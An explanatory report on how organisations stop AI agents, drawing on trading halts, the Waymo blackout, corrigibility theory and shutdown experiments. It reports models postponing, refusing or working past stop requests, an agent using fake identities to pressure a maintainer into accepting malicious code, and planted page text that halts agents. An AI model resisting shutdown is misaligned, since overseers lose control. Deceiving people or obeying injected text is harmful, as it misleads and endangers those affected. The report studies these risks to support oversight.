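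1. While the agent works, the surrounding software records every task it starts, schedules or delegates, along with the permissions each task uses. The agent cannot edit this record.
2. When a stop condition occurs, a shutdown controller uses the record to find all the related work.
3. The controller disables any task that would start when the agent's signal disappears. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops.
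4. The controller stops the agent, cancels running and waiting tasks, turns off schedules and revokes access.
5. It disables saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If other agents have already acted on them, it may have to stop that work too.

A separate program then checks that everything has stopped.

The third step also applies to the company's own safeguards. A watchdog that launches a replacement after 30 seconds of silence will treat a shutdown as a crash. Cloud services often restart failed programs automatically. The controller has to turn off all of these restart mechanisms before it stops the agent.

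If the agent has started 200 tasks and each takes half a second to cancel, the controller needs 100 seconds to work through the record, and an instant transfer would already have gone through by then. The company can block the bank login first and then follow Lu's order for everything else. This is unlikely to trigger the script that waits for the agent's signal to stop, because the agent is still running and sending it. Blocking the login could still trigger a task that monitors the login itself, so the company should consider such tasks when choosing what to block first.

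How well the procedure works depends on the record. Lu acknowledges that gaps in it make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. If the invoice company doubts its record, it can disconnect every machine the agent could reach, but this would also stop the warehouse from printing delivery notes. That disruption would be justified for a large fraud but not for one doubtful bill.

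### Payments that have already left

Suppose that at 10:06 the bank's log shows more than $5,000 paid within an hour to recently added accounts, and the invoice system triggers its stop. The agent is partway through a batch of 20 payments:

| State of the payment | Number | What happens after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the payer's queue | 9 | The controller cancels them, and they never reach the bank |
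| At the bank, scheduled for tonight | 6 | They go out unless someone cancels them there |
| In transmission when the login failed | 1 | Nobody knows until the bank looks up its unique number |
| Completed as instant transfers | 4 | The money has gone, and the company can only ask for it back |

The agent has stopped completely, but six more payments will leave the account tonight unless someone acts. An opinion article in Gulf News similarly warns that a dashboard showing no activity can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

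If the company normally cancels scheduled payments through the payer's login, blocking that login first would leave the company unable to cancel the six payments. The shutdown controller therefore needs a second login that can cancel payments but not send them. Giving this login to a program is fairly safe, since the worst it can do is delay payment of legitimate bills.

No controller can recall the four completed transfers. Lu states the general limit that shutdown can only stop activity still under the operator's control. An agent's effects can also be harder to trace than a bank transfer. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which an agent with permitted internet access tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. Stopping the agent earlier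 would have prevented further messages, but the fake identities and the messages already sent would have remained.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of an owner failing to stop a fast automated system in time comes from stock trading. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

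Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The company had installed new code on seven of its eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old function's activation flag, so orders meant for the new code set off the old function on the eighth server. An earlier change had also disconnected the counter that stopped the old function when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

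SMARS generated over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources.

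Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it misbehaved. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Disconnecting SMARS from the market first would have given them time to find the cause safely.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate of $2.5 million a second, an automatic block at the limit would have taken effect within the first second. Even if the positions had grown a hundred times more slowly at the start, the block would have taken effect in under a minute and a half.

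The company could have used such a block without knowing which server was at fault. It would only have needed to measure the total and close the route that all the orders passed through. In the invoice system, the payer's cap on each batch does the same for payments.

The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010, and it requires brokers to have controls that:

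- prevent orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole;
- reject orders that exceed limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's chief executive had signed a defectively worded certificate less than five months before the loss. The company's reviews had never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Ten months before the loss, another Knight system had used test data in live trading and cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others needed similar protection.

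Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, concludes that brokers should have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. The European Union's Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, explicitly requires algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. As with the invoice company's six scheduled payments, this can cancel orders that are still waiting but cannot undo trades that have gone through.

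Knight's loss is strong evidence that automatic limits work better than relying on people to react when a system acts thousands of times a second. It also shows that a legal duty and a signed certificate do not guarantee a working control. But SMARS was an ordinary program that repeated one mistake through one route, so the case cannot show how well a limit would hold against an agent that looks for other ways to trade. As with the split invoice payments, a limit on the total across all accounts should hold better than a separate limit on each.

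### Kill switches for sale

Security companies began to sell kill switches for AI agents in 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, claims its AI Kill Switch can stop an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut it off from the customer's network. Of the stopping points above, this covers the process and the network. The article does not mention logins held with outside companies or the connection to the model, so a buyer would need to ask about both.

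The switch is part of the Falcon Guardian platform. According to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*, the platform lists the AI agents on a company's Windows and macOS computers, including ones that staff installed without approval. The list is valuable because a company cannot stop an agent it does not know about. An agent running on a supplier's server would probably need another method.

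The chip maker Nvidia launched a product called Sentry on 28 September. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine those that go outside their boundaries. The descriptions of both products come from vendors or brief news reports and include no independent tests of how quickly the products work or how often they fail.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is the easier part, and that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, doing it in time and proving afterwards what it did. Parnes also works for a security vendor, but Knight's experience supports him. Its staff could see from the moment the market opened that something was wrong, but they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find the source.

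Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert advises companies to list their agents, sort them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity, according to IT Brew. If one group misbehaves, the company can revoke that group's access and leave the others working. A mistaken stop disrupts less work when the groups are small, so staff can act on weaker evidence.

A company can also make stopping the default when nobody is sure. Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that activity triggering its most severe monitoring alerts should pause unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Thirty minutes is still too long for the fastest systems. At its average rate of loss, about $10 million a minute, Knight would have lost about $300 million in that time.

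### Copies beyond any one switch

All of these methods assume that the operator controls at least one thing the agent needs. When only the developer runs the model behind an agent, the developer always has that control, because every new decision requires a request to the developer's computers. Refusing those requests stops the agent from planning further steps, wherever its harness is running.

A model with published weights does not depend on its developer in this way, because anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. The developer could release the model with software that requires permission before each run, but whoever controls the computer can remove that check. The same is true of stolen weights.

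Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal shutdown switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. Each operator can stop its own copies of an AI, and a cloud company can turn off the machines it rents out. This works only for copies that someone has found and whose operator is willing to act, and a criminal using a copy to forge invoices will not shut it down.

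For a company's own agents, running the model locally can make shutdown easier. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, as Turner describes them, the agent has no external connection and uses a model hosted on site. The company then controls the process, the network, the model and the machine, and can shut them all down without asking a supplier. But disconnecting the building from the internet no longer separates the agent from its model, so the company also has to cut the connection between them inside its own network.

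Rebholz recommends ordinary security measures against other people's agents, such as detecting attacks and blocking access. The invoice company cannot shut down a fraudster's agent, but it can block the address the forged invoices come from and keep refusing to pay accounts that nobody has verified by phone.

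## Whether AI agents stop when told to

A forced shutdown can leave work half-finished, such as a payment not recorded in the books. A stop request gives the agent time to record the payment, list the remaining invoices and close its files, but the company has to rely on the agent to comply.

*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which includes stopping any sub-agents. For example, an agent can answer "stopping now" while a script it started keeps paying invoices.

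For an ordinary fault, the company could ask the agent to stop, give it 20 seconds to finish tidily, and then cut its login whatever it replies. Suspected fraud still calls for cutting the login at once, because an agent that makes six payments a minute could send two more in those 20 seconds.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

An agent can resist shutdown simply because it has a goal that it cannot reach once it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. An agent told to clear every overdue invoice by Friday will fail if a clerk switches it off on Wednesday, so stopping the clerk would help it succeed.

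Soares and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted agents that tolerate or assist attempts to change them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them. They tried to adjust an agent's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best Soares and colleagues achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to protect the switch, so a slight advantage from disabling it could lead the agent to do so.

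### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a different kind of agent, which aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the invoice agent is deciding whether to pay a batch early. It estimates an 80% chance that this will gain the company $10,000 and a 20% chance that it will cost the company $30,000. Paying at once is worth $2,000 on average (0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 30,000). If the agent waits for a clerk who always decides correctly, the clerk will allow the good batches and stop the bad ones, so waiting is worth $8,000 on average (0.8 × 10,000). The agent therefore does better by not disabling the switch.

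This reasoning becomes weaker as the agent grows more confident or the clerk makes more mistakes. For simplicity, assume that the clerk is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction:

| Agent's belief that the batch is good | Value of paying at once | Value of waiting for a perfect clerk | Clerk's error rate above which the agent prefers not to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,000 | $8,000 | 43% |
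| 99% | $9,600 | $9,900 | 3% |
| 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0% |

An agent that is certain it is right will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Sometimes bypassing the person is the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

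Designers cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing actions to propose. The model also assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the switch. An agent with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Interruptions during training

Agents could also learn to resist being stopped. Suppose the company trains its agent by rewarding it for each payment, and a clerk keeps interrupting it when it handles foreign invoices. The agent might learn to avoid foreign invoices, or to avoid the clerk. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts Orseau and Armstrong's argument in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that an interrupted learner may learn to disable its stop button.

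Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary, forced change in the agent's behaviour, and limit how often interruptions occur. Under these conditions, *off-policy* learning methods, which can learn the best behaviour from a record of different behaviour, reach the same result as they would without interruptions. This keeps interruptions from distorting what the agent learns, but it does not give an agent that already understands its off switch a reason to leave the switch alone.

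### Thornley's theorems and an objection

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause it.
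- Agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- Agents patient enough to be useful will pay a cost now to influence a later press, and more patient agents will pay more.

Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 points to an agent and being shut down is worth nothing. There is a 30% chance that someone will press a shutdown button, or 10% if the agent interferes, so interfering is worth 20 points. If the press is ten steps away and the agent values points 10% less for each step it has to wait, it will give up as much as about 7 points now to interfere. If it values them half as much for each step, it will give up only about 0.02. The more impatient agent is easier to shut down, but it would be of little use for a project that takes a week.

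Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the condition that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep working and still stop on request. The request also carries information, since people usually ask an agent to stop because something is wrong.

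Thornley answers that developers don't know how to train an agent to respect people's wishes reliably. Thorstad replies that imperfect training is far from enough to produce an agent that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. His standard suits a debate about human extinction, but an agent that ignores one stop request in twenty could badly harm a company, and theory cannot settle how often agents ignore such requests.

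Proposed solutions have drawbacks. One is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but Thorstad objects that such agents pass up useful work. In his example, an agent collecting coins can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five, but it does so only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) looks for an agent that never finds it worthwhile to block a shutdown that people want. *The Law of Stop* points out that this solution still depends on whether the surrounding systems can cope when the agent moves to a safe state.

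### Testing seven models with stop requests

Other experiments have found that some models resist shutdown in some situations. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, a study published in October with Thornley among its authors, measured this across many ordinary programming tasks:

1. They took the record of an agent's work on a task and cut it off at a chosen point.
2. They inserted a stop request and asked a model to continue from there.
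3. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask the software to check the request's digital signature.
4. If it asked for a check, the software confirmed that the request was genuine and let the model respond again.

Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with a programming agent. They tested seven models with six requests at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. All six requests told the agent to stop. They were a plain order, an emergency halt from a human overseer, notices of a production incident, a scheduled shutdown and a cancelled task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget.

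A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or tried to carry on working. The overall rates of non-compliance were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
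| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures overstate how often the models stopped, because they leave out empty or unusable replies that neither stopped nor continued the work. The models registered a stop in 96.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 90.3% on Terminal-Bench and 96.7% on SWE-chat. DeepSeek stopped in only 71.5% of tests on Terminal-Bench. In the other cases, a harness that waits for the agent to confirm that it has stopped would have received no confirmation.

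Some non-compliance may be due to confusion. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that Biyani and colleagues could classify by reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" command. Such mix-ups made up nearly half of all non-compliance with the plain order to stop, so they probably inflate Qwen's 18.2% non-compliance rate for that order.

Only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench formally postponed or refused the stop request. The rest mostly issued more task commands, so checking what an agent does after a stop request is more reliable than searching its replies for a refusal.

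### The reasons that models gave

A separate AI model sorted the responses by their stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (39%), followed by the task coming first (22%). On SWE-bench, about half the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and in 14% the stated reason was that the work was nearly finished. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a request was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because it had completed a fix and not yet submitted it.

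A stop request is useful because it lets an agent finish in an orderly way, but that is close to continuing so that it can submit finished work. The company can make the difference clearer by deciding in advance what the agent may complete. For example, the request could allow the agent to record payments it has already sent, but not to send another.

Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the tests of video agents, a budget warning helped by getting agents to wrap up and answer. Combining that warning with an order to stop gives the agent conflicting cues. When Biyani and colleagues ran the tests without signatures, models disobeyed this combined request more often than any other on both benchmarks (20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench). Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of its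 Terminal-Bench tests with this request.

Few responses explicitly treated the warning as a deadline, so haste may explain only part of this. Still, designers can easily keep budget reports and stop orders in separate messages.

### Real requests and planted ones

In the runs without signatures, the agents received the same six requests as plain text and could not check who had sent them. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench reached 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Claude Fable 5, which had never been non-compliant there when it could check the sender.

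The two sets of runs used different scoring. Without signatures, any response that did not stop counted as non-compliant, including the unusable replies that the main results left out. Comparing how often each model stopped is therefore fairer. Claude Fable 5's stopping rate fell from 93.9% to 77.0% without signatures, a smaller change than in the headline figures. DeepSeek stopped more often without signatures, perhaps because it had fewer ways to give an unusable reply.

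Biyani and colleagues also hid the overseer's emergency halt in files and database results that the agents read. A model should ignore such a message, because anyone who can write to the file could have put it there.

| Model | Stopped on Terminal-Bench, with signature check | Stopped on Terminal-Bench, without check | Stopped by planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
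| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that readily obeyed real stop requests were often also easier to stop with planted ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that, without a way to check who sent a request, agents that ignore fewer real ones end up obeying more planted ones.

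The trade-off is not strict, however. The real-request figures average six messages, while the planted requests all copied one of them, the overseer's halt. When that message was real, DeepSeek and Kimi obeyed it every time and Claude Fable 5 obeyed it 96% of the time, yet these models stopped for few or none of the planted copies. They could apparently tell a message addressed to them from one placed in a file. Each model received only 32 planted requests, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

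### Limits of the test

The models continued recorded histories, and the software blocked any task commands they issued. A "stop" was therefore a reply in the correct form that ended no running process, and nothing real depended on it. The models may have noticed this, since outside AI judges rated the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts as very likely to be tests. The judges found the SWE-chat transcripts about as natural as records of real use.

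The stated reasons may not be the causes of the behaviour. A model that calls a request suspicious might have carried on anyway.

Biyani and colleagues also tested only whether a model obeys a request to stop once it receives one. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would get a perfect score. The models were pursuing tasks set by a user, so the results are weak evidence of how a model that had learned a harmful goal in training would behave. All three datasets involve software work, and an agent doing other work, such as paying invoices, could behave differently.

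Models differ widely in how often they comply with even a simple order. In a further test, 19 models received a plain, unsigned order to stop. Fifteen failed to comply in 10% of cases or fewer, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 44% and the small Qwen 3.5 9B in 78%. A company should therefore repeat the test with its own tasks whenever it changes models.

### Checking who sent the request

A digital signature lets a recipient check a message's sender. The sender uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it but cannot forge another. In ShutdownMod, the signature covered the request, the task's identifier and the time of issue, so a signature copied from yesterday's batch would fail the check for today's batch.

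Models could choose whether to check a request's signature, and GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a check for only 7% of requests on Terminal-Bench. It still stopped nearly every time, which is risky if a request is forged. Other models confirmed the signature and kept working. Non-compliance was usually lower after a successful check, but because the models chose when to check, this does not prove that checking made them comply. The planted requests appeared only in runs without signatures, so the experiment did not measure how many false stops a signature would prevent.

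It would be safer for the harness to check whether a stop request is genuine. In the invoice system, a clerk's request could arrive through a channel that suppliers cannot write to, so the harness would treat the word "stop" in an invoice as ordinary invoice text. On receiving a request through that channel, the harness would verify the signature, refuse all further payments, give the agent one turn to list its unfinished work, and then end the run. The run would end whether or not the agent cooperated, though the records might be less tidy if it didn't.

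The check should be stricter when a false stop would do more harm. If unpaid invoices can safely wait a day, the company might pause the agent in response to an unsigned request while a clerk phones the supposed sender. An agent that watches for fraud needs a stricter check, because a thief would benefit from a pause.

### Stopping someone else's agent with text

A company has no signing key or harness for a fraudster's agent, but it controls the web pages that the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a page can halt such an agent. Their benchmark, KillBench, contains 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. They placed one of four texts on the second page that each agent visited:

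| Text on the page | Average share of agents that halted |
|---|---|
| AutoGuard, written and selected by an automated search to persuade the model that its task is illegitimate | 47.1% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% |
| A legal warning that cites real laws | 22.6% |
| A string of characters optimised to trigger a refusal | 3.7% |

The figures count agents that halted as soon as they encountered the text, and exclude those that had already refused the task on their own. The highest rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an agent that used Grok 4.3 and could see images. Results varied greatly by model. Averaged over all four texts, 46.2% of agents using GPT-5.2 halted, compared with 8.9% of those using Gemma 4.

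An operator who expects such text can remove most of its effect. When Lee and colleagues instructed the agents in advance to ignore messages telling them to halt, AutoGuard's average fell from 56.8% to 16.4%, and the handwritten command's from 62.9% to 7.7%. An operator could also delete the text before the model reads it. The benchmark doesn't measure this, because every agent that had not already refused saw the text. Its figures are therefore upper limits on how well these texts would work in practice.

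The texts also stopped legitimate agents. An agent using GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 harmless tasks on ordinary pages, but 22.0% with AutoGuard and 0.8% with the handwritten command. A shop that put such text on every page would block its customers' shopping agents as well as criminals' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to sensitive pages, such as account settings and bulk downloads.

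KillBench counts it as a success when an agent obeys text from a page or file that its operator did not write, but ShutdownMod counts obeying such a planted request as a failure. As developers make agents better at resisting prompt injection, such text on a web page will probably stop fewer of them. Each KillBench result comes from a single run, and Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the agents that kept going succeeded in causing harm. A website owner could add such text with little effort as an extra obstacle, but should still rely on access controls that work regardless of how the agent responds.

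## What happens after a stop

An agent leaves its work half done whether it stops on request or has its access forcibly revoked. Someone has to decide in advance what state the system should be left in, how to repair the unfinished work, and who will do the job in the meantime.

### Choosing a safe state

A metal press is safe when switched off, as long as something holds up the raised tool. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, and even circling an airport is safe only while the fuel lasts. A car in moving traffic has to reach a place where nobody will run into it before it stops.

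Software can also be unsafe when it is off. Suppose the invoice agent is moving 5,000 supplier records to a new table and deletes each one from the old table after copying it. If it stops after 3,000, neither table is complete, and a payer that uses either one won't find some suppliers.

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

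Designers can test a proposed safe state by asking what would happen if the system stayed in it for a minute, an hour or a weekend. Invoices can go unpaid for a weekend without harm, but a car stopped at a junction may become a hazard within minutes.

### Failing closed and failing open

A system *fails closed* if it blocks everything when a control stops working, and *fails open* if it lets everything through. A bank vault should stay locked in a power cut, while a fire exit should unlock. The better choice depends on whether wrongly blocking something or wrongly letting it through does more harm.

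Payments should usually fail closed because most bills can wait. The choice is harder for an agent that screens the company's email for forged invoices. If the agent stops, failing open lets forgeries reach the staff, while failing closed also blocks customers' orders. The company could fail closed only for the dangerous messages, those that ask for a change of bank details, and deliver the rest.

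Attackers can exploit either choice, by crashing the checker to get forgeries past it or to halt the company's work.

### Undoing unfinished work

*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. Databases do this with *transactions*, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent copies and deletes each supplier record in its own transaction, a stop between the two steps leaves that record in the old table. If the whole move were one transaction, a stop before it finished would return all 5,000 records to the old table.

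Restoring a backup is cruder, because it also removes correct changes others have made since the backup. If the company backs up its supplier table every hour, it can lose up to an hour of the clerks' corrections. PocketOS at first had to use a three-month-old copy.

Rollback cannot reach outside the system. If the agent has paid the wrong supplier, restoring the payment log makes matters worse, because the log will then show no payment although the money has gone. The company needs a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets the earlier one:

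| What the agent did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Marked an invoice as paid | Mark it as unpaid | Reports that already used the wrong status |
| Told a supplier that payment was coming | Send a correction | A supplier who has made plans |
| Paid a regular supplier twice | Deduct the excess from the next bill | A shortage of cash until then |
| Paid a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall the money | Probably most of the loss |

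Compensation works less well further down the table, so an agent should do the steps that are hardest to undo last. If it checks the order, records the planned payment and only then pays, a stop at most points leaves nothing to recover.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

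Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

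In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave the following figures for noon to 11 pm:

- 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point.
- They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help.
- More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the rest.

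Congestion and other drivers' behaviour also caused some of these stops, so not all of them happened at dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops rather than separate cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals matches Waymo's percentage.

SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later, nearly an hour after requests rose far above their usual level.

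### When a whole fleet stops at once

Each car followed a sensible rule, since other drivers can usually get around one car that waits two minutes for advice. But the blackout led many cars to ask for help at about the same time, so the rule failed across the fleet in a common-cause failure.

A small overload can produce long waits. Suppose 800 cars each send one help request an hour, and remote staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If a blackout doubles the requests to 1,600, the backlog grows by 400 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits about 20 minutes. Waiting cars also slow traffic, which may cause other cars to send requests. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

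Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the fault appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a problem with the cars' software. Waymo's remedies address both operations and software. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests.

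With fewer requests, the cars make more decisions without human help, which is an improvement only if they handle dark junctions well. Waymo stated in its filing that they did so in the vast majority of situations, but it gave no error rate. SFCTA reports that at a hearing in March 2026 the company also declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

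The remedies may not be enough in a larger emergency. Smith notes that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Koopman, who wants proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. A backup team would shorten the queue but could not help a car that has lost its connection. The car therefore needs a safe state it can reach without remote help, such as stopping at the side of the road.

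Waiting also uses energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of power while idling in holiday gridlock in July and then blocked traffic for hours.

Reducing the fleet before a full stop leaves fewer cars to get stuck. Waymo says it did this before a storm on 18 November 2026 and then paused its service around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down.

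### Halting a stock market

Stock exchanges also stop many participants at once, under rules they publish in advance. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts, known as *circuit breakers*, after the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the current rules. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

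A trading halt gives people time to gather information instead of selling in a panic. But it also prevents them from selling if the news gets worse, so some may sell early to avoid being stuck. Their sales push prices closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A move of 5% in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. The index fell 7% on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the market opened. Regulators suspended the mechanism that evening. A spokesman said it was not the main reason for the slump, but its negative effect had outweighed its positive one, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

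The thresholds were tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, notes that they would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. They were also close together, so when trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, and anyone who wanted to sell had reason to hurry. However, BOFIT attributes part of the slump to the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders.

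### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a mathematical model in which prices swing more as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. They also examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading volume rose as the market neared a threshold, with volatility rising faster the closer it got (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). This fits the model, but large falls tend to bring heavy trading even without a halt, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed.

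The MWCB Working Group studied the four American halts of March 2020 and reached the opposite conclusion, finding no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. After each halt at 7%, the index fell further, to lows between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, but never reached the 13% threshold. On another day it fell 6.07% and recovered without a halt. WFE, an industry association of exchanges, likewise found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. Both groups represent organisations that run such halts, and their evidence comes from ten days of one crisis.

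The Chinese evidence is also mixed:

- *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.
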